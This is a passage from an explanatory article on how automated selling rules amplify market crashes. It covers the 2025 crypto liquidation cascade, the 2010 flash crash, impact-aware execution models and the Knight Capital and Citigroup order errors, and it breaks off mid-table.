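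The feedback was surprisingly weak. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used the Hyperliquid records to calculate how far each dollar of forced selling moved the price and how many dollars of forced selling each further price move triggered. The product of the two, called the loop gain, stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a shock that lowers the price by $1 ends up lowering it by $1.25. About 88% of the forced selling that reached the order book after the cascade began came in the first 30 minutes. That looks more like one huge shock hitting many liquidation prices at once than a slow chain reaction.

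The vault helps explain the low figure. It absorbed 63% of forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million sold in the worst minute, and kept them off the order book. Garcia Seuma therefore expects higher gains on exchanges without a vault.

The bigger limitation is that the measurement covers only one exchange, Hyperliquid, whose prices also responded to trading elsewhere. If a forced sale on another exchange lowered the price on Hyperliquid, the measurement counts that drop as part of the outside shock. An exchange measured alone may look harmless, as the eighteen traders in the first section did when tested one at a time. Nobody has yet measured the gain across all exchanges.

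### When the exchange's own price was wrong

A liquidation engine can also start selling because it misprices the collateral. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, let customers post tokens such as USDe, which is meant to be worth $1, as collateral and valued them at the prices on its own market. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that USDe briefly fell to $0.65 on Binance while barely moving on other platforms. At that price, 10,000 USDe counted as only $6,500 of collateral, so a trader could be liquidated even if the position itself had lost nothing. If the trader had pooled collateral across several positions, the other positions could be liquidated too, because pooling ties the liquidations together, as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) explains.

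Normally, traders would have closed the gap by buying USDe cheaply on Binance and selling it elsewhere. But several exchanges had outages or delays that evening. White, who writes a newsletter on the industry, describes customers whose trades didn't go through and whose stop orders didn't trigger. Binance acknowledged in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) that some of its modules failed briefly after 21:18 UTC.

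Binance denies that its prices caused the crash. In a statement quoted by The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), it put the market's low point at 21:20 to 21:21, before the severe mispricing that began after 21:36. It later said about 75% of liquidations came before the mispricing, according to cryptonewz (2026). If these times are right, the faulty prices can't have started the crash, but they could have added to it. Binance accepts that they contributed to some liquidations, according to AMBCrypto. Outsiders can't fully check its timeline because, unlike Hyperliquid, it doesn't publish its liquidation records. In all, it offered customers and businesses about $600 million in compensation, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

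Afterwards, Binance added the tokens' redemption value to its reference prices and set a soft minimum price for USDe. It also said it had improved its use of prices from other exchanges, tightened its limits on price deviations and strengthened its circuit breakers. These changes address faulty collateral prices but do little about high leverage or sales triggered by a correct price. Smaller liquidation waves have continued. *Why Is Crypto Down Today?* (Daodu, 2026) reports one of almost $1 billion in mid-October 2026.

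### Selling by choice and selling by rule

A fund manager who cut positions on 8 August 2007 protected the fund but pushed prices against every other fund with similar shares. The crypto liquidation engines protected the exchanges in the same way, and their sales brought the next trader closer to liquidation. Fund managers had some discretion, at least until their lenders stepped in, and those who held their positions until Friday 10 August recovered much of their loss, while liquidated crypto traders had no position left when prices recovered.

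The losses and selling also built up more slowly in 2007, over days. Khandani and Lo think Friday's rebound may partly reflect new investors who had noticed the bargains. Most of Hyperliquid's forced selling was over in half an hour, which left such buyers very little time to respond.

Secrecy made the 2007 episode hard to foresee, but the 2025 episode happened even though Hyperliquid's rules and positions were public. Across seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025, Garcia Seuma found that neither the amount of leverage beforehand nor the thinness of the order book predicted how severe the crash would be. A map of the prices at which liquidations would start might predict severity better, but the available records were too short to test it.

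## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike the crypto exchanges' liquidation engines, which sold because traders had run out of collateral, the seller at the centre of the 2010 flash crash chose to sell and could have spread the sale over a day or more. The seller was a US mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed. It sold S&P 500 futures to protect against a fall in the shares it owned, using an execution algorithm that set the pace of selling by how much others were trading, regardless of price.

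The main official account is the final report that SEC and CFTC staff released on 30 September 2010. It replaced preliminary findings from May, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. All times here are New York time.

### A sale paced by volume

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. Orders waiting to buy the E-mini, the most actively traded S&P 500 futures contract, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

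At 2:32 the fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This sale took about 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast.

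Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very large numbers of contracts but hold few for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44, while the program was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and at the same time sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY also fell about 3%.

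Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace until then, the program alone would have used them up in about 23 seconds.

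### How the program's sales raised its own target

The 9% rule relies on high volume as a sign of plentiful liquidity, but volume also rises when the same contract changes hands many times before it reaches an investor who wants to keep it. Suppose the program sells one contract, and ten high-frequency traders pass it along before an investor buys it, making 11 trades in all. The program then sells 9% of 11, or 0.99 of a contract, in the next minute, although investors have bought only one.

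A short formula shows how the selling builds up. The program sells S contracts this minute, each of which sets off m further trades, and other trading adds B contracts a minute. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (B + (1 + m)S).

Each contract sold therefore adds 0.09(1 + m) contracts to the next minute's sales. This factor is a loop gain like the one in the first section, except that sales lead to more sales without any change in price. If the gain is below 1, the selling rate settles at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m)). The gain reaches 1 when m is about 10. At or above that value, the rate keeps growing until the order is complete.

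The table assumes that other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Gain | Selling rate settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 a minute | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 a minute | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 a minute | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90,000 a minute | 13 minutes |
| 11 | 1.08 | No resting point | 11 minutes |

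The third row matches the real sale only by coincidence, since the 10,000 is invented. But the sale can become dangerously fast well before the gain reaches 1. Leaving the program's own trades out of the volume count would hardly have helped, because the gain would then be 0.09m, which reaches 1 when m is about 11 instead of 10. A price limit or a fixed cap on sales per minute would have been more effective.

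It is unclear how large m was. According to the staff report, the program responded to rising volume by selling faster, although investors and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the report's release, probably overstates the effect of this feedback by saying it produced the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 in total and investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. Much of the selling, and some of the extra volume that sped up the program, came from other traders.

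### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that Stop Logic takes effect when a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6% at that day's low. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning.

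The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders before the next sale could use them up. Selling pressure eased, the price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising quickly. The market could evidently absorb very fast selling once enough buyers had returned.

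The timing makes the pause the most likely reason for the turn, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) is less sure that the pause was enough on its own. Its study of the full order book suggests another possible cause. The public record of SPY trades had become increasingly delayed, so traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a warning label, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could tell good data from bad. The paper calls this explanation preliminary and accepts that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear.

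The pause also didn't reconnect the futures and share markets. In the minutes after it, SPY traded above the E-mini by a gap that reached five or more index points, which arbitrageurs would normally close almost at once. Nasdaq's order book for SPY usually responded to a change in the E-mini's price within about eight milliseconds, but Aldrich and colleagues found no such response until roughly 2:55.

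### Everyone pauses separately

Shares had no equivalent of the E-mini's pause, and none of the market-wide halts introduced after 1987 took effect. But many firms that provided liquidity had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move. Many of these systems stopped at about 2:45, while the exchanges stayed open and sell orders kept arriving.

Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to start again. They told investigators they had wondered whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms widened their spreads, others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Those that switched to manual trading could cover only some of their usual stocks. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves also began sending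 them to the exchanges, which increased the competition for the few remaining buyers.

In some stocks, market orders could trade only against stub quotes, which market makers placed at prices far from the market to satisfy a rule that they must always offer to buy and sell. Shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Many of the worst trades came from small investors, some of whom had placed stop orders to limit their losses.

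After the close, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. This removed the most extreme results, but also gave firms a reason to stay out of a crashing market. If a firm bought a $40 stock at $10 and resold it at $20, the purchase would be cancelled because it was 75% below the earlier price, but the sale would stand because it was only 50% below. The firm would then owe shares it didn't have and need to buy them at about $40, turning a profit of $10 a share into a loss of $20. Firms had to weigh this risk during the crash without knowing where the cut-off would be. Regulators later published clearer rules for cancelling trades, and introduced trading pauses and then price bands for single stocks.

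Most share trading, measured by volume, was still fairly orderly. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

### Was the sale too small to matter?

Waddell & Reed said in May 2010 that it had not intended to disrupt the markets. CME Group (2010) defended the sale the day after the staff report came out. It described the orders as genuine hedging for a $75 billion portfolio, and pointed out that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran.

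The 9% figure is weak evidence, because the program's target nearly guaranteed it. In every row of the table above, the program's share of trading is 9% or less, including the row where its selling grows out of control. It is better to compare the order's size with the number of contracts that short-term traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that tie each E-mini trade to an account. They found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. The order was more than 12 times as large, so slower investors or arbitrageurs had to take most of it.

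Nanex, a market data company, defended the seller on different grounds. It claimed that the program submitted only limit orders that waited for buyers. If so, the program could hardly have used up the buy orders itself. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders.

### What the high-frequency traders did

High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and measured how their holdings moved with the price from second to second. This relationship was not significantly different during the fall than over the previous three days, although it did change for ordinary market makers.

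High-frequency trading may still have done harm on 6 May. When no slower investor wants the contracts, a trader who quickly resells them puts them back on a falling market. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders did about 55% of the selling that used up the last buy orders before the price dropped a step, compared with 34% of all selling into existing buy orders. They behaved similarly on 6 May. In an early version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version mainly tests whether their behaviour changed, so the two versions can both be right. The test also covers less than 14 minutes of falling prices, so it could have missed a modest change.

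### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to it by spoofing. A spoofer misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders without intending to fill them. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts Sarao's alleged profits at $40 million. According to the complaint, Sarao's program typically placed four sell orders of 600 contracts each at the fourth- to seventh-best prices in the E-mini order book. The orders were close enough to the current price for other traders to see, but far enough away that they were unlikely to be filled.

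The order book does contain signs of this. Aldrich and colleagues found unusually many sell orders in the half hour before the crash, mostly at the fifth-best price and beyond. But several days in late April and early May had a similar imbalance and no crash. They then used 34 trading days to estimate how an extra 2,400 sell orders at those four levels affected the price over the next five seconds. The estimated fall was at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%), while the crash was about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May itself, as one would expect if Sarao's program happened to be active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

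They conclude that the spoofing is highly unlikely to have caused the crash. An average across mostly calm days can't fully rule it out, because the same orders might have a larger effect when buyers are already leaving. The researchers acknowledge that some trading programs may have detected imbalances deep in the order book and withdrawn in response. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't settle whether the spoofing caused the crash.

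### Why the price fell so far

Even if the fund company's sale set off the crash, its size doesn't explain a fall of 5%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated price impact from more than 400,000 trades in individual stocks and scaled the result up to the whole market. For a sale of this size they predict a fall of 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%. They suggest that speed accounts for the difference. Three days after the 1987 crash, futures fell 22% during another very fast sale, which the press attributed to George Soros. The model predicts a fall of about 6%. In both cases prices recovered within minutes. When the French bank Société Générale sold a much larger position over several days in 2008, prices fell 9.4%, close to the predicted 10.8%.

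Speed is a plausible explanation, but two fast crashes are limited evidence, and the prediction for 2010 leaves out the other investors who were selling that afternoon. The fund company's earlier sale of similar size, which was spread over hours, is also a useful comparison, though market conditions may have been better then.

Fast selling also seems to have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits. These firms had been buying futures and selling shares for several minutes, and because the market moved only one way, they had no chance to reduce those positions. If so, limits meant to protect each firm removed a group of buyers from the futures market when they were most needed.

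It is less clear how much working arbitrage would have helped in the last seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders for SPY were equivalent to only about 1,200 E-mini contracts, roughly as many as were left in the E-mini itself. Over the whole episode, though, losing outside buyers was expensive for the fund company. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen find that a breakdown in arbitrage can be extremely costly for a large seller who trades in only one market.

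## Execution algorithms that count their own impact

The seller in the 2010 flash crash used a program that tied its pace to trading volume and didn't account for the cost of selling faster. An impact-aware execution algorithm includes that cost in its objective. It sets the pace that minimises the combined total of the price impact of selling quickly and the risk that the price falls for other reasons during a slower sale.

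### The Almgren-Chriss model

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) sets out the standard model, which splits price impact into two parts. Permanent impact lowers the market price for the rest of the sale, by an amount that depends on how many shares the trader has sold, not how fast. Temporary impact lowers only the price of the shares being sold at that moment. It grows with the speed of selling and disappears once buyers return. Permanent impact costs the trader the same at any speed, so only temporary impact matters when choosing how fast to sell.

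Suppose a trader sells X shares at an even pace over T days. If h measures temporary impact, each share sells for hX/T less than the market price, which costs hX²/T in total. Meanwhile the price moves at random by about s dollars a day, and the trader still holds some of the shares. The variance of the proceeds is s²X²T/3, where the 3 comes from averaging the square of a holding that shrinks steadily to zero. Multiplying the variance by the trader's risk aversion, c, turns it into dollars:

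cost plus risk = hX²/T + cs²X²T/3

A longer sale makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(3h/(cs²)).

Almgren and Chriss give a test case of 1 million shares at $50 each, in a stock that trades 5 million shares a day and has a daily volatility of $0.95. They set h at 0.0000025, so selling 50,000 shares a day costs 12.5 cents a share. They set c at 0.000001, which means the trader would pay $10,000 to remove a typical swing of $100,000. With these values, the best duration for an even-paced sale is 2.9 days.

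| Time taken | Temporary impact | Charge for risk | Total | Typical swing in proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 days | $1,734,000 | $434,000 | $2,168,000 | $660,000 |
| 2.9 days | $867,000 | $867,000 | $1,734,000 | $930,000 |
| 5.8 days | $434,000 | $1,734,000 | $2,168,000 | $1,320,000 |

Halving the trading time doubles the impact cost and raises the total cost by 25%. Small mistakes add little to the total cost, and taking 20% too long raises it by less than 2%.

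With no deadline, the model's best plan sells about 45% of the remaining shares each day instead of an equal number, which removes much of the risk early and lowers the total by another 13%. The trader can fix this plan in advance. Under the model's assumptions, past prices contain no information about future ones, so recalculating halfway through gives the same plan. A program that follows it doesn't sell more in response to a falling price, so it adds nothing to the loop gain.

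The formula for T no longer contains the order size X, which is a weakness. T would also be 2.9 days for an order of 10 million shares, which would then need to make up 69% of the stock's normal volume. Almgren and Chriss recognise the problem, which comes from assuming that impact grows in proportion to trading speed, and suggest using a higher h for larger orders.

### What the square-root law changes

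Real orders follow the square-root law instead. An order of Q shares moves the price by roughly the daily volatility times √(Q/V), where V is the daily volume. The best evidence is from Tokyo, where Sato and Kanazawa could follow every account. The average exponent was 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data and 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders, close to the 0.5 of a square root rather than the 1 of a straight line.

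The law also appears in other markets. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) estimates an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 futures orders by the investment firm Capital Fund Management. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reports that a square root fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares better than a straight line. This evidence is weaker because Vasaikar had to infer from anonymous records which trades belonged to the same order, and fixed the exponent at 0.5 instead of measuring it.

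More surprisingly, the law contains no term for speed. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one traded at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. The Almgren-Chriss formula predicts ten times as much temporary impact for the faster order. Models in which impact fades gradually predict about 3.2 times as much. In the data, the two orders have essentially the same impact.

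If waiting doesn't reduce impact, it only adds risk, and the trader should sell sooner than under the linear model. Taken literally, the square-root law implies selling everything at once, which can't be right. If the trader in the test case sold the million shares in one hour, the linear model would predict a cost of $16.25 a share, a third of the price. The square-root law, with the average figures from Tokyo, would predict about 23 cents, the same as for a sale over three days. Neither prediction is believable, because only about 770,000 shares normally trade in an hour. Kyle and Obizhaeva's underestimates of the fast crashes in 1987 and 2010 also suggest that speed matters a great deal when sales are extremely fast.

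Researchers still disagree about what causes the law. Bonart attributes it to arbitrageurs, who keep price changes unpredictable. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this would require market participants to identify which anonymous trades come from the same trader. They suspect instead that the law follows mechanically from the need for the volumes bought and sold to balance. Until the cause is known, traders can safely rely on the law only at speeds and sizes where researchers have measured it. Bouchaud and colleagues put the usual range at orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume.

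### Caps, price limits and pauses

A participation cap keeps an order's pace within a familiar range. For example, a program might sell no more than 10% of the stock's usual volume, and could finish selling the million shares in two days. The program can sell more slowly than the cap allows, whereas a volume target like the one in 2010 requires it to sell faster when volume rises. The cap is based on usual rather than current volume because the order itself can inflate current volume.

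With a price limit, the program stops selling below a set price. This reduces the loop gain because the program sells less as the price falls, whereas a stop order sells more. But the order may never finish, and if the price is falling because of bad news, the trader is left holding the unsold shares as they lose value.

A program can also slow down or pause when the spread widens or few buy orders are left. In the Almgren-Chriss formula, a thin order book means a higher h. If h rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the optimal sale takes ten times as long.

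These controls work much better if the deadline can move. Suppose the program in the test case stops for a day after its first day of selling but still has to finish on time. It must then sell the remaining 653,000 shares in 0.9 days, at more than twice the original pace. XIV's issuer had to hedge by 16:15, and crypto liquidation engines sell as soon as a trader's collateral runs low. Neither could wait long, so a better estimate of impact would have helped them little unless their rules also changed.

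### What a better impact model is worth

Hey and colleagues calculated what a trader loses by using the wrong impact model. Their trader buys on a forecast that the price will rise and must decide how much of the predicted gain to lose to impact. For a long-term forecast, the best share of the gain to lose is half if impact is linear and two-thirds if it follows the square-root law. A trader who wrongly assumes linear impact therefore trades too little and misses some profit. A trader who assumes that impact levels off more than it does places oversized orders, which can turn a correct forecast into a loss.

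The trader also needs to know how long impact lasts, which is very hard to measure. The best estimate from the futures orders was 0.2 days, but changing it by a factor of ten barely affected how well the model fitted the data. Profits are much more sensitive to errors in this estimate. By the paper's approximate formula, for a forecast that fades over about a day, a trader who assumes a quarter of the true time loses about 4% of the available profit, while one who assumes four times the true time loses nearly all of it. Beyond that, the strategy loses money. Hey and colleagues advise choosing the more cautious end of the plausible range. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) also finds that expected cash falls as a trader's assumed impact moves further from the truth.

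These results come from models, so they offer tentative support for counting impact but don't show how much money impact-aware programs save in practice. To measure that, a firm could randomly assign similar orders to an impact-aware program or a simpler one, then compare the prices they got.

### When the market changes

Almgren and Chriss treat price movements as random and independent of the trader's own sales, except for the effects captured by the impact terms. They allow for scheduled news, such as an earnings announcement, by preparing a separate plan for each outcome. For surprises, they recommend watching the market and reacting quickly.

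If volatility doubles and the program updates s but not h, its calculated best time for the sale drops from 2.9 days to 1.4. The program then sells twice as fast into a falling market, and if its sales raise volatility further, it has created a feedback loop. If h had quadrupled as well, the best time would not have changed. A program can measure volatility from public prices within minutes but has to infer its own impact from noisy results, so it will probably detect the rise in s first. Almgren and Chriss also suggest allowing for surprises by setting s higher from the start, which speeds up the sale too.

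Past data may not help much in estimating the new value of h. The orders that Hey and colleagues studied averaged about 0.1% of a day's volume, and none exceeded 10%. An average over ten years of mostly small orders contains little information about a large sale during a crash.

### Many careful sellers at once

The standard model also counts only one trader's impact. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2016), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, replace the random background with a very large number of traders who each solve the same kind of problem. Each trader's trades permanently move the price for the others. The solution is an equilibrium in which no trader can do better by changing only their own plan.

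In this equilibrium, each seller expects the others to push the price down, so it tries to sell before they do. With the paper's reference values and a day as the unit of time, a group of identical sellers sells half its shares in about half a day. If their sales had no lasting effect on the price, this would take about a full day. Total permanent impact is the same at either pace, but by the model's formulas, the faster pace nearly doubles each seller's temporary impact cost and raises cost plus risk by 22%. All the sellers would do better at the slower pace, but a seller who slowed down alone would get the lower prices left by the others.

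Traders can end up close to the same equilibrium without knowing that they are in such a game. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle show that this happens when each trader estimates the market's total buying or selling from noisy data and adjusts day after day, as long as permanent impact is small enough. The model is theoretical and its parameters are invented. It also keeps temporary impact constant however many people are selling, so it probably understates the damage in a real crash. Still, it shows that counting other traders' impact can make a program sell faster when slower selling would be better for the market.

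### Trading against a foreseeable seller

In the same model, a trader with nothing to sell may profit by joining the sellers and buying back later. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) studies this strategy when one trader is forced to sell. The extra selling makes the price fall too far before it recovers, and the distressed seller gets less.

For example, suppose a fund must sell 1 million shares, and every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. Selling alone, the fund pushes the price from $50 to $40 and gets an average of $45. If a predator sells 500,000 shares over the same period, the price falls to $35 and both get an average of $42.50. The predator then buys back 500,000 shares as the price recovers from $35 to $40, paying an average of $37.50. The predator earns $2.5 million, which is what the fund loses compared with selling alone.

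The extra $5 fall can also push other leveraged investors into forced sales. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that a trader can profit from triggering another trader's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets. A fund that estimates only its own impact would expect an average of $45 in this example and get $42.50.

Predatory traders can exploit a forced sale only if they know about it. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that a market can trace anonymous trades to one trader, which suggests that ordinary large orders are fairly hard to target. The danger is greater when the need to trade is public, as it was for XIV. A seller with no public rule or deadline can make detection even harder by varying the size and timing of its orders. In the Almgren-Chriss test case, modest departures from the best pace would barely raise the total of cost and risk.

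## Order limits and kill switches: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Accounting for price impact helps only if a program sends the orders its owner intended. On 1 August 2012 an order router at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, spent 45 minutes trading shares that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost over $460 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked most of it, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

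### How 212 orders led to 4 million trades

Knight's router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded, and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to three steps:

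1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, but nobody noticed because nobody retested the function.
3. In late July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines how the router handles an order. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require anyone to check.

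On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. In another 38, they made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%.

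The shares Knight owned and those it had shorted were worth nearly the same, so a move in the whole market can't explain much of the loss. Knight's own effect on prices is a more likely cause. Its buying had raised the prices of some shares and its shorting had lowered the prices of others, and it then had to reverse these trades.

### Knight's disconnected controls

The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The e-mails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

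After the market opened, the unwanted positions went into an account with a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace of about $2.5 million a second, they would have passed this limit within a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Senior staff saw the positions growing on Knight's main risk monitor. It had no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so people had to watch it and already know the limits to spot a breach. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

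Knight had a control that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. The firm had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Some of Knight's trading strategies shut down automatically when their losses reached a limit, but the router, one of the firm's main connections to the market, had no automatic shutdown.

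Technology staff had to look for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to all eight.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much an early halt would have helped, assuming that positions and losses grew at a steady rate.

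| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

It probably overstates the losses from an early halt, because selling a small position moves the price less than selling a large one. Even so, a person who took only a minute to understand the problem and stop the router would have let through about 60 times as much trading as an automatic limit that took effect after one second.

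### What the rules require

The US already had a rule meant to prevent such failures. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It took effect in July 2011, with some parts delayed until November, so it was fully in force eight months before Knight's failure.

The rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject orders that break price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these financial limits and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule doesn't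 specifically mention a kill switch.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight missed another warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. The firm fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure cost, so the threat of a fine probably added little to the firm's incentive to prevent it.

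The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6 and set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), are more specific. They came too late to apply to Knight, but several of their requirements correspond closely to what went wrong there.

| RTS 6 requirement | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Firms test new algorithms outside the live system, and a designated person authorises their use | Nobody checked that the new code was on all eight servers |
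| Firms limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent | The router had no adequate check on outgoing orders |
| A trading system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on | The router kept repeating the same orders |
| Monitoring systems send alerts within five seconds | The risk monitor sent no alerts |
| Firms can immediately cancel any or all of their open orders | Staff had no procedure for halting the router |

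The last requirement is the kill function. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its guidance that a firm should be able to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. To withdraw the right subset, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

At Knight, cancelling open orders would have achieved little unless the router also stopped sending new ones. Even then, the firm would still have held the positions it had already acquired. RTS 6 therefore requires plans for managing such positions and for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

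### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

By 2022 Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight had lacked. One of its traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field by mistake. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created 349 orders totaling $444 billion.

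The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the system used a default price of -1 and the field showed -58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

A box with 711 warnings then appeared, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator that supervises large UK banks and investment firms, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The others, almost 650, were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of these concerned a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, but it showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. A final box did show the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

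The table follows the basket through Citigroup's controls, using figures from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the UK's markets regulator.

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Soft warnings | None |
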